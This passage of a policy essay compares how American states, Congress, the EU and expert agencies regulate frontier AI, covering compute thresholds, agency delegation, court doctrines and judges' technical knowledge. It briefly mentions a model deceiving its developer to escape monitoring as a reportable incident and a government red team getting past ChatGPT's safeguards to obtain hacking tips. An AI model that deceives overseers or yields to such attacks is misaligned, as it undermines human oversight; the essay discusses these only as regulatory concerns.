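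Supporters of preemption say that companies cannot follow fifty sets of rules. Houchin argued in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) that a patchwork of state laws would put the country behind China while doing little for consumers. There is also a democratic case for a national rule. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest large state can set the rules for people who cannot vote there.

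Brad Carson, ARI's president, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake". He said state legislators have protected the public from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups asked for federal rules that set a minimum and let states go further.

The complaint that state laws create a patchwork of rules is weak against the frontier AI laws that exist. California, New York and Illinois have much the same definitions and duties. California allows 15 days to report most serious incidents and the other two allow 72 hours, so a company that reports such an incident within 72 hours meets all three deadlines. The complaint is stronger against laws that other states might pass later, particularly if two states imposed incompatible requirements on the same model.

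Congressional opinion has shifted towards the states, at least among members who write bills. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft in September would still have overridden state AI laws. Jacobs, however, calls her bill "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and neither of the bill's two main rivals would displace stronger state laws.

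### Ignorance or disagreement

Some of the disputes were technical. Under the state laws, a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring is a critical safety incident, but the June draft left this out. Whether a regulator needs to hear about such incidents depends on what they show about the model's later behaviour, which is a question for researchers. The boundary between developing and deploying a model is also partly technical, because developers keep modifying models after release.

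The arguments that held up the bills were mostly about power. Congress had to decide whether companies or officials would write the safety standards, whether government staff or private auditors would do the testing, and whether states could demand more. Knowing more about machine learning would not have settled how members should vote on these questions. The SAFE AI Act raises an even larger question of values, because it would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

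Legislators' ignorance may have done harm in the provisions that were argued over least. State laws defined a frontier model by a number of computing operations, and the June draft and then the July bill kept the same number. Legislators may have copied the definition because it was sound, or because nobody had offered them anything better.

### Europe's AI Act

The European Union started earlier and attempted much more. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act that sorted systems by their intended purpose. The Act would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and impose strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. The drafters chose to regulate uses instead of techniques so that the law would last. But models built for no particular purpose did not fit this scheme. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, in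 2020, so the drafters could have known about such models.

National governments had begun discussing rules for general-purpose systems before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and its success made the lack of such rules hard to ignore. The European Parliament voted in June 2023 for duties on the developers of the underlying models. That November, with negotiations almost over, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models and asked for codes of conduct instead. France and Germany had young AI companies they hoped would compete with the American ones. Europe's governments understood the technology far better by then than they had in 2021, and they argued largely about who would bear the cost of the rules.

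The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 that phases in duties for developers of general-purpose models. Every developer must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangers, reduce those dangers, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents.

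| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited uses begin |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can fine developers of those models; original date for high-risk uses such as hiring |
| 2 August 2027 | Older general-purpose models must comply; original date for high-risk AI inside regulated products |
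| 2 December 2027 | Latest date for high-risk uses such as hiring under the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal |
| 2 August 2028 | Latest date for high-risk AI inside regulated products under the same proposal |

The Digital Omnibus is a package of amendments to EU digital laws that the Commission proposed in November 2025. The Commission sought the delays mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready. Legislators had left those details out of the Act, which kept it short and adaptable, but its duties then had to wait for the standards bodies to finish their work.

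The rules for general-purpose models, which negotiators added last, therefore took effect before the rules for high-risk uses that the Commission had designed the Act around. On the Omnibus timetable, some of the high-risk rules would begin more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the Act.

### Faster laws in three states

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, about nine months after its introduction, and it took effect in January 2026. Counting the work on SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, the effort took about twenty months. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after securing amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois legislators had passed their own bill, SB 315, by the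 time the federal draft appeared in June 2026, and the state had enacted it by October, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California, New York and Illinois had advantages that Congress lacks. Democrats controlled both chambers and the governorship in all three states, and none of the bills had to survive a filibuster. New York and Illinois could also borrow from California's legislation.

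SB 53 passed faster than the European Act partly because it requires less. The Act covers systems ranging from chatbots to AI in lifts, whereas SB 53 covers a handful of developers and mainly requires them to disclose their own safety plans and follow them. Illinois went further by requiring independent audits. The effects of these laws also depend heavily on how officials apply them, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices to influence AI governance well outside the state.

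### Defining a model by its training compute

A frontier law has to define which models it covers. The American laws and bills use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. SB 53 and the federal drafts set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25, a tenth as much.

Engineers estimate the total from two quantities. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four more to correct the parameters, so

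training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying parameters by tokens, then by six, gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is well above the European threshold and well below the American one.

Compute appeals to legislators because a developer can calculate it before training starts, and an official can check the figure against records of chips and running time. Nobody can test what a model can do until it exists. However, compute measures the resources used to make a model, while the risk to the public comes from the model's abilities.

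The definition can also leave gaps. Developers often continue training a finished model to improve it, so the FRONTIER Act counts the operations used in later substantial modifications as well as those in the original run, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The June draft would have covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, which could have exempted a well-funded laboratory that had no product to sell yet. The July bill's definition of a frontier developer has no revenue test.

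### How a fixed threshold drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that rate continues, the compute needed after *t* months to match a model that once took 10^26 operations is

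10^26 × 2^(−t/8).

Suppose a legislature sets a threshold of 10^26 operations because models trained with that much compute seem powerful enough to need oversight. After one year, a developer can match such a model with about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. After two years it takes 1.25 × 10^25, an eighth of the original amount, and after three years about 4.4 × 10^24. The statutory threshold is still 10^26, so an equally capable model can now fall far below it.

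The study's plausible range for the halving time was five to fourteen months, which would put the two-year figure between 3.6 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25. Even at the slowest rate, a model trained two years later with less than a third of the threshold compute could do what the legislature was worried about. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which can give it abilities one would not expect from its own training compute.

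As chips improve and companies spend more on them, more models cross any fixed compute threshold each year. The threshold may eventually cover models that are no longer near the frontier.

These two trends call for opposite corrections. An official would have to lower the threshold to keep covering models of a given ability, and raise it to keep the law focused on the few most advanced models. A technical agency can calculate either number, but the choice between them depends on whether the law is meant to control a fixed level of danger or to watch whichever companies are ahead. That choice is a question of values, and a legislature that delegates the threshold without saying which aim it wants leaves the agency to decide it.

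### Ways to keep a statute current

One remedy is to write a broad standard, such as "take reasonable care", instead of a precise rule, such as "report within 72 hours". In September senators were considering such a standard, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

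Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that a rule takes more work to write, because the legislature has to settle its content in advance, while a standard takes more work to apply, because someone has to decide what it requires in each case. Rules therefore save work overall when the same situation comes up thousands of times. Frontier development involves few companies and many new situations, which favours standards. But what counts as reasonable care normally depends partly on established good practice, and a young industry has little of that. Officials may end up treating whatever the leading companies already do as reasonable.

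Legislators can also set a precise number and let an agency change it. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend the compute threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, although Parliament or the member states can object. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model isn't one. This is probably the best answer to drift. But it makes planning harder for a company whose next model may fall on either side of the threshold, and it moves some of the lobbying from the legislature to the agency, where fewer people are watching.

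A sunset clause ends a law, or part of it, on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In the June draft, both the ban on state laws and CAISI's authorities would have expired after three years. The time limit made the ban easier to accept, but companies could have waited for CAISI's authorities to lapse. Renewal can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the law's merits. Roll Call reports that objections to a federal cybersecurity agency helped hold up long-term renewal of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about threats without breaking competition law.

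Mandatory reviews require less effort but are weaker. Under the June draft, CAISI's director would have recommended each year, from the start of 2028, whether to update the main definitions, but somebody would still have had to act on the recommendations. If Congress had passed the draft in late 2026, CAISI's authorities would have expired in late 2029, after perhaps two rounds. The EU requires the Commission to assess its lists of high-risk and prohibited uses every year, which at least forces officials to look for gaps.

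### Acting early without getting stuck

"Future-proofing" means drafting a law so that later technology will not make it obsolete. Its critics argue that legislators can do this only by writing so vaguely that they leave the real decisions to others, or by guessing what will stay the same. The Commission guessed in 2021 that AI systems would continue to have identifiable purposes. The critics think legislators should instead write for the technology they have and make the law easy to change.

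That advice suits some legislatures better than others. The EU was able to close the gap in its AI Act because the proposal was still under negotiation when ChatGPT arrived. If the Act had passed in 2022, closing the gap would have required a new legislative proposal. Congress finds it especially hard to amend statutes, so it has more reason than most legislatures to give an agency some power to revise the details.

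Legislatures have good reason to pass laws before they can get every detail right. California's first attempt failed, and its second was modest but gave New York, Illinois and Congress something to build on. Early laws can also require companies to report incidents, which gives later legislators evidence that companies might otherwise keep to themselves.

An early law can still be worse than none if it prevents a better one. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the June draft the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it as written. It thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, is harsher about a draft that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim argues that the draft could make it legally harder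 than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model, and could delay stronger rules by using up Congress's willingness to act.

Strong bills also have a timing problem. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after enactment. By then, at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, matching a given model would take about a fifth as much compute. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately after enactment, but for the first year and a half would have to recognise the danger without most of the testing system the bill is supposed to create.

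## Handing the technical decisions to expert agencies

Scherer gave the usual answer to complaints that legislators know too little, which is that the legislature should set the goals and delegate the technical rules to a specialist agency. Congress might, for example, ban companies from releasing any model that gives an amateur substantial help in making a biological weapon. The agency would then choose the tests, decide what score is too high, and replace a test once developers had learned to train for it.

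A legislature that delegates decisions to an agency keeps some control. Scherer points out that it can cut the agency's budget, question its officials at hearings or take the power back. If the agency's rules work well, the legislature can write them into a statute.

### The case for an agency

A legislature can design an agency for a single problem and staff it with people who already know the field. Scherer quotes James Landis, who helped create the New Deal's financial regulators, on how expertise comes from working on one problem "fifty-two weeks a year, year after year". A senator who sits on several committees or a judge who sees an AI case every few years cannot do that. An agency can also publish what it learns about a product's risks, which may change how people use the product before any rule is ready.

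Scherer feared that developers would outbid agencies for the best people, and also asked what would count as expertise in AI. Someone who has spent years on computer vision may not be able to assess a language model.

Governments have managed to hire some capable technical staff. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the staff of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models. But recruits cannot bring a developer's unreleased models or current test results with them, and what they remember soon goes out of date. An agency needs either a legal right to see these models and results or the developer's goodwill.

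### What American courts let Congress delegate

For forty years after the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Chevron*, American judges reviewing an agency's reading of a statute it administered first asked whether Congress had settled the question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, they accepted the agency's reading as long as it was reasonable.

The Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a case about whether herring boats had to pay for the federal observers they carried. Judges must now decide for themselves which reading of a statute is best. At oral argument that January, Justice Elena Kagan illustrated the stakes by asking the lawyers to imagine that Congress had passed an AI law. Congress can hardly see a week ahead on the subject, she said, so the law would have gaps, and Congress would presumably want people who know about AI to fill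 them.

Chief Justice John Roberts answered in the majority opinion that the meaning of a statute is a legal question, and that judges are the experts on legal questions. Judges may still find an agency's view persuasive, and they must give weight to its findings of fact. Suppose a law covers anyone who "develops" a frontier model, and a firm modifies a model that another company trained. The agency's finding that the modified model is more dangerous would carry weight in court, but a judge would decide whether the firm had "developed" it.

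Under *Chevron*, the agency could also have changed its reading of the statute as the industry changed. Now a court's reading generally stands until the court revisits it or Congress amends the statute. For AI, this loss of flexibility probably matters more than the judges' lack of technical training.

The major questions doctrine limits the power a US agency can claim under an old or vague law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency claiming power over a matter of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. An agency that tried to license frontier models under a general power to protect consumers would probably lose in court.

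The nondelegation doctrine restricts Congress itself, which may not simply hand over the legislative power the Constitution gives it. Since 1928, however, the Court has asked only that a statute contain an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Opponents of regulation hoped for a stricter test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service. The Court upheld the fund by six votes to three. Kagan wrote for the majority that Congress had made clear the fund's purpose and the limits of the agency's power.

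Congress can therefore still delegate a great deal if it does so explicitly. Roberts acknowledged in *Loper Bright* that a statute may authorise an agency to define a term or to judge what is "reasonable". The court then checks only that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. An AI statute could require the commerce secretary to define "covered frontier model" by rule and revise the definition every year. It could list the factors to consider, such as training compute and measured abilities, and state that its aim is to prevent mass casualties. That wording should be valid under all of these doctrines. Kagan's objection still applies to gaps that Congress doesn't foresee.

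### Who can fire the experts

Scherer wanted an independent agency whose leaders would be shielded from electoral politics. Congress traditionally provided this protection by letting the president remove an agency's heads only for good cause, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court had approved this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935).

In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, which was not a cause for removal under the statute. Slaughter sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (29 June 2026). Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the FTC exercises executive power because it makes binding rules, investigates businesses and takes them to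 court, so the president must be able to remove its commissioners at will. The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

An AI regulator that wrote binding rules and fined companies would look much like the FTC, so Congress could no longer protect its leaders from dismissal. The Court left room for exceptions, possibly including the Federal Reserve. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that in a separate ruling the same day, the Court found that the administration had not let a Fed official argue her case before Trump fired her. The Court also said that not every office Congress creates necessarily has executive power. An office that only tested models and reported the results to Congress might qualify for an exception, particularly if it belonged to Congress itself, but it could not order a developer to do anything.

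Roberts defended the ruling by arguing that voters can hold a president accountable for what an agency does only if the president controls it. He added that agencies freed from the president often become more subservient to Congress rather than more scientific. Justice Neil Gorsuch went further in a concurrence quoted in the Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, calling the idea of neutral rule by technical experts a bit "quaint".

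The accountability argument is strong for decisions about how much risk to accept but weaker for measurements, such as safety test results. A president who has promised that American AI will lead the world has a stake in what a safety test finds, and voters who never see the result cannot hold anyone responsible for it.

### Three AI offices compared

CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office all examine frontier models for their governments, but their resources and powers differ greatly. Transformer put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including part of a temporary loan, and reported that the British institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the institute's staff at roughly 100, which implies about 30 at CAISI. The European Commission says the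 EU AI Office, which is part of the Commission, has more than 125 staff, but many of them work on research funding and industrial policy and do not test models.

| | CAISI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 30 | About 100 | More than 125, on all AI policy |
| Funding | $10–15 million a year | About $80–90 million a year | About €46 million at its start in 2024 |
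| Pay | Ordinary federal scale, which stops just below $200,000 | Up to about £145,000 for technical staff | EU salary scales, with many specialists on temporary contracts |
| Access to models | By agreement with companies | By agreement with companies | Can demand documents and access |
| Power over a dangerous model | None of its own | None of its own | Can restrict or withdraw it and fine the developer |

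The British institute has no legal powers, but it finds weaknesses in AI systems and tells companies about them so that they can fix them. Its "red team", which tests systems by attacking them, got past the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published reports on their mid-2026 models listed several vulnerabilities found by the institute and none found by CAISI. Companies have a reason to cooperate because the expert testing is free, but that reason disappears if the institute wants to delay a profitable release.

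The EU AI Office has the strongest powers of the three. The Commission can use it to demand information about a general-purpose model, test the model or have outside experts test it, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to use these powers only since August 2026, and it struggles to match the salaries at the companies it supervises.

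CAISI lacks the funding of its British counterpart and the powers of its European one. The think tank IFP estimated that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the Trump administration's AI plan. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took the job, partly because it was hostile to Anthropic. His replacement resigned within months. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

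In Transformer's account, expert evaluations seem to have had little influence on the government's move against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI appears to have tested the technology days before the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took it offline, but the decision came out of a contest between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

By October the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) feared that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring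 it more prominence and money, and both could happen. None of this depended on *Trump v. Slaughter*, since CAISI was never independent, but the ruling prevents Congress from making the agency independent, the remedy it would once have chosen.

### The voluntary review of frontier models

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that gave security agencies the leading role in reviewing frontier models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) told them to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out or assist cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.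 The order states that it authorises no mandatory licence or approval.

A May draft of the order allowed up to 90 days for review, while some in the industry wanted 14, the lobbying firm BGR reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump had planned to sign the draft on 21 May but pulled back because he thought it would hurt American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The British team's six-hour success indicates that thirty days is long enough to find some serious flaws, but no period of testing can show that none remain.

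The order is narrow for a technology with so many uses. Coverage depends on a model's cyber abilities, so a model that was unremarkable at hacking but dangerous in biology could escape review. Developers can decline review, but they are under some pressure to accept it because the Commerce Department has already used export controls against one company's models.

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House had finished the detailed framework by its August deadline but would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a pledge at the White House to adopt internal controls and independent audits.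 The title of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* suggests that the pledge is not legally binding. The administration has not explained how it will check that the companies comply.

### Scherer's certificates

Scherer's own proposal is a new agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Someone harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence, meaning that a company had failed to take reasonable care. Uncertified systems would still be legal, but their makers, sellers and operators would be strictly liable. They would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful, and the victim could collect the full amount from any one of them.

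Suppose a hospital uses a diagnostic tool built on an uncertified model, and a wrong answer injures a patient. The patient could recover full damages from the hospital, which would then have to sue the tool's maker and the model's developer for their shares. Hospitals would therefore have a strong reason to ask for certified systems, and developers would have a reason to apply for certification.

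An applicant would hand over its source code, its test results and anything else relevant to safety, and the agency would run its own tests. The agency could certify a system only for certain settings. It would publish its standards in advance, and the legislature would have to approve its definition of AI, since the definition would determine the extent of the agency's power. If a victim won a case over a certified system and the companies responsible could not pay in full, a public fund would pay the rest.

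The scheme divides the work sensibly, but it suits a diagnostic tool better than the general model it is built on. Developers update general models often, customers modify them, and a certificate limited to certain settings means little when users choose the setting. Courts would have to work out whether the version that caused the harm was the certified one. Liability also deters a company only up to the value of its assets, and a catastrophe could cause far more damage than that. Scherer accepted that if AI poses a catastrophic risk, a system like the FDA's approval of new drugs might be necessary.

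*Trump v. Slaughter* creates another difficulty for Scherer's proposal, which relied on an independent board to keep politics out of certification. A president who can dismiss the board can influence which companies get protection from lawsuits, and that protection could be worth billions of dollars.

### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) argue that governments lack technical knowledge and industry standards lack democratic authority. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar who was then also affiliated with OpenAI, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. They propose that governments set the outcomes they want, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private companies to achieve them. Every AI developer or user covered by the law would have to buy regulation from one of these companies.

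A private regulator could write rules, monitor its clients, penalise violations and invent better ways to regulate. Hadfield and Clark describe a bank regulator that builds its own machine-learning tools and continuously samples each bank's transactions. They expect competition to attract investment that governments would not make in such tools. A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries, which would help with a technology that crosses borders.

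The June draft of the Great American AI Act adopted part of this idea by requiring large developers to hire licensed auditors. But, as Transformer points out, it would not have forced developers to follow the auditors' recommendations. Hadfield and Clark's regulators, by contrast, would have real power over their clients.

Developers might choose whichever regulator is easiest to satisfy. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, measured a similar problem. Factories there hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported readings just inside the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the standard, and their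 factories polluted less. But the changes that made auditors more honest also stopped factories from choosing them, and competition in Hadfield and Clark's market depends on developers being free to choose their regulator.

Their scheme also needs outcomes that a government can measure. Accident rates work for cars because there are enough accidents to count. A government can't wait for enough AI-assisted biological attacks to calculate a useful rate, so it would have to judge private regulators by their test methods. That would require much of the expertise it had hoped to get from them. In *Consumers' Research*, the US Supreme Court accepted a private company's role in running the telephone fund because the company remained subordinate to the agency, so a licensed AI regulator in the United States would probably need an agency above it with the final say.

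### Capture, information and accountability

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to regulate. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this normally happens, because of the same imbalance Komesar described between a concentrated few and the wider public. Officials may hope for jobs in the industry later, or they may hear its arguments every day and seldom hear anyone else's.

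AI regulators are at high risk of capture by the companies they oversee, because a small pool of experts moves between those companies and government. The secrecy of the White House framework increases that risk. Stan (2026) observes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones, while open-source developers were mostly left out. But the White House removed Burns, an expert, partly because he came from a company it disliked, which doesn't fit the theory of industry capture well. Politicians can capture regulators too, and shielding an agency from one kind of influence may expose it to the other.

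Agencies can also fail because companies control the information they need. The Federal Aviation Administration, which has regulated aircraft for decades, let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a House committee found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the plane's flight-control software. Engineers understand airliners much better than anyone understands frontier models, so an AI agency that relied on developers' own tests would be in a weaker position than the FAA. The power to run its own tests may therefore help it more than a larger budget.

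Weak accountability is hardest to justify when an agency works in secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the executive order for letting the NSA director both set the threshold for covered models and decide which models meet it, with no outsider able to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, assess the models, while government officials keep the final decision. The tests could remain classified, which is reasonable for tests of hacking ability.

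Most findings do not need that protection. ABC News contrasts CAISI with the agency that crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. Members of Congress began asking in August why CAISI's reports had stopped, but they had little leverage because Congress had never written the centre's duties into law. In June, a House committee had approved a bill to establish the centre by statute, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), and a duty to publish would be easy to add.

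## How judges handle technical evidence

Since *Loper Bright*, American judges have had final authority to interpret an AI agency's statute. They also decide which experts a jury may hear when somebody sues over harm from an AI system. Few judges have technical training, but that matters much less if a court can teach them what a particular case requires. Judges already decide cases about surgery and bridge design without being surgeons or engineers. Critics who doubt that judges can handle AI cases well tend to conflate two claims, that judges do not understand technology and that court procedure cannot teach them.

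### How an American court learns technical facts

Each side in a lawsuit normally hires its own experts, who write reports, answer the other side's questions under oath and then testify. Sheila Jasanoff argues in *Expert Games in Silicone Gel Breast Implant Litigation* that American courts suffer "if anything from a surfeit of expertise", most of it produced for the parties. An AI developer could easily pay several distinguished researchers to defend its safety tests, but the judge would have difficulty telling whether they were right.

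In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects, the Supreme Court made federal judges "gatekeepers" of scientific testimony, who must check that an expert's methods are reliable before a jury hears the expert. The Court suggested asking whether the theory can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method errs, what standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. In 1999 the Court extended the judge's duty to technical experts such as engineers, and many states have adopted similar rules. Koehler (2019) calls the guidance "sensible, but vague", because it does not explain how a judge should recognise an acceptably low error rate.

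Judges can also get help from outside the parties' teams. They may hold a tutorial where experts explain the science before anyone argues about the evidence, or appoint a special master to handle a technical part of the case. Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets them appoint an expert witness, whom both sides can cross-examine. A technical adviser helps the judge understand the evidence but does not usually testify.

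### What judges understand about science

The best-known evidence on judges' scientific knowledge is *Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001), a survey of a representative sample of 400 state judges. The main telephone interview had an unusually high response rate of 71%. The judges overwhelmingly supported the gatekeeping role, but only 5% clearly understood falsifiability, the idea that a scientific theory must make predictions that evidence could prove wrong. Chief Justice William Rehnquist had written in *Daubert* that he was "at a loss to know what is meant" by the term.

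Only 4% of the judges clearly understood error rates, which is more worrying for AI cases. Suppose a university punishes students whose essays a program has flagged as AI-written, and the program wrongly flags 2% of human work. If AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays and the program catches 90 of them, it will also flag 18 of the 900 that students wrote themselves. One in six of the accused students is therefore innocent, although the maker's expert can truthfully testify to an error rate of 2%. A judge who doesn't understand that the 2% is a share of human-written essays, not of flagged ones, may let a jury conclude that only 2% of the accused students are innocent.

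Some judges do know what to ask about technical evidence. In *Up to the courts*, Skene (2019) retells a story from Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York. In 2008, a firearms examiner wanted to testify that shell casings from a crime scene matched the defendant's gun. Rakoff asked for the error rate of the examiner's method, and the examiner answered "Zero".

Judges became stricter about expert testimony after *Daubert*, but they did not necessarily assess it more scientifically. *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony* (Krafka, Dunn and colleagues, 2002) compared surveys of federal judges from 1991 and 1998. The share who had limited or excluded some expert testimony in their latest civil trial with experts rose from 25% to 41%. In 1998, they usually did so for traditional reasons, such as irrelevant testimony or an unqualified witness. They cited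 an unknown or excessive error rate in fewer than 2% of the cases where they excluded evidence.

More recent surveys have found similar results. For *The Gatekeeper's Toolbox*, Jurs (2015) invited 996 judges in six states and received 158 complete responses. Asked which of the *Daubert* factors helped them, 96% of judges chose general acceptance and 70% chose error rate, the least popular factor. Judges who rely on general acceptance are in effect asking what experts in the field think. This is sensible when the experts have settled views, but researchers on frontier AI still disagree about what many safety tests measure.

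Experience on the bench does not seem to give judges the technical knowledge they lack. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* describes a survey of 160 American judges, who averaged 55% on a test about eyewitness memory, a subject that criminal courts deal with constantly. Judges with longer careers did no better. Training may help. In a national survey by the forensic-statistics centre CSAFE (2025), judges with more extensive training in forensic evidence reported excluding more of it. But they may have been more sceptical to begin with, and some of the evidence they excluded may have been sound. Judges in the survey also underestimated the error rates of most forensic methods, but much less than lawyers and the public did, so leaving these questions entirely to a jury would probably make matters worse.

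A developer's reputation could also mislead a court. *Current state*, a review of research on DNA evidence, cites a study by de Roo and colleagues in which judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers struggled to recognise flawed forensic reports and examined reports from well-known institutions less closely. Courts might likewise examine a safety report less closely if it came from a famous AI laboratory.

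### Judges and AI

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. More than 60% of the respondents had used an AI tool in their work, mostly for legal research, but only 22% used one weekly or daily. When asked about training, 45.5% said court administrators had offered them none on AI, and another 16% weren't sure whether they had. Three-quarters of the judges who were offered training attended it, so judges seem to lack courses rather than interest. The National Center for State Courts told Law360 that it knew of no state court system that requires judges to take AI training (*As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags*, 2026).

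The federal survey may overrepresent judges who care about AI. Only six appeals judges answered it, although appeals courts set most of the precedents that other judges follow. It also measured judges' use of AI, but a judge who searches for cases with an AI tool every day may not know how its maker tested it.

### "The nine greatest experts on the Internet"

People who think judges are ignorant of technology often quote Justice Kagan. In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the family of an American student killed in the 2015 Paris attacks argued that Google was partly responsible because YouTube had recommended Islamic State videos. Section 230, part of a 1996 law, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. The Supreme Court had to consider whether the section also protects a site's recommendations.

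Kagan said at the hearing, "We really don't know about these things," and added that the justices were "not like the nine greatest experts on the Internet", according to the transcript published by Tech Policy Press. But she understood the argument well enough to see that it could also make search engines liable for how they rank results. She wondered why the technology industry "gets a pass" when other industries must pay for the harm they do. She also worried about how a court could draw the line, and asked, "Isn't that something for Congress to do, not the Court?"

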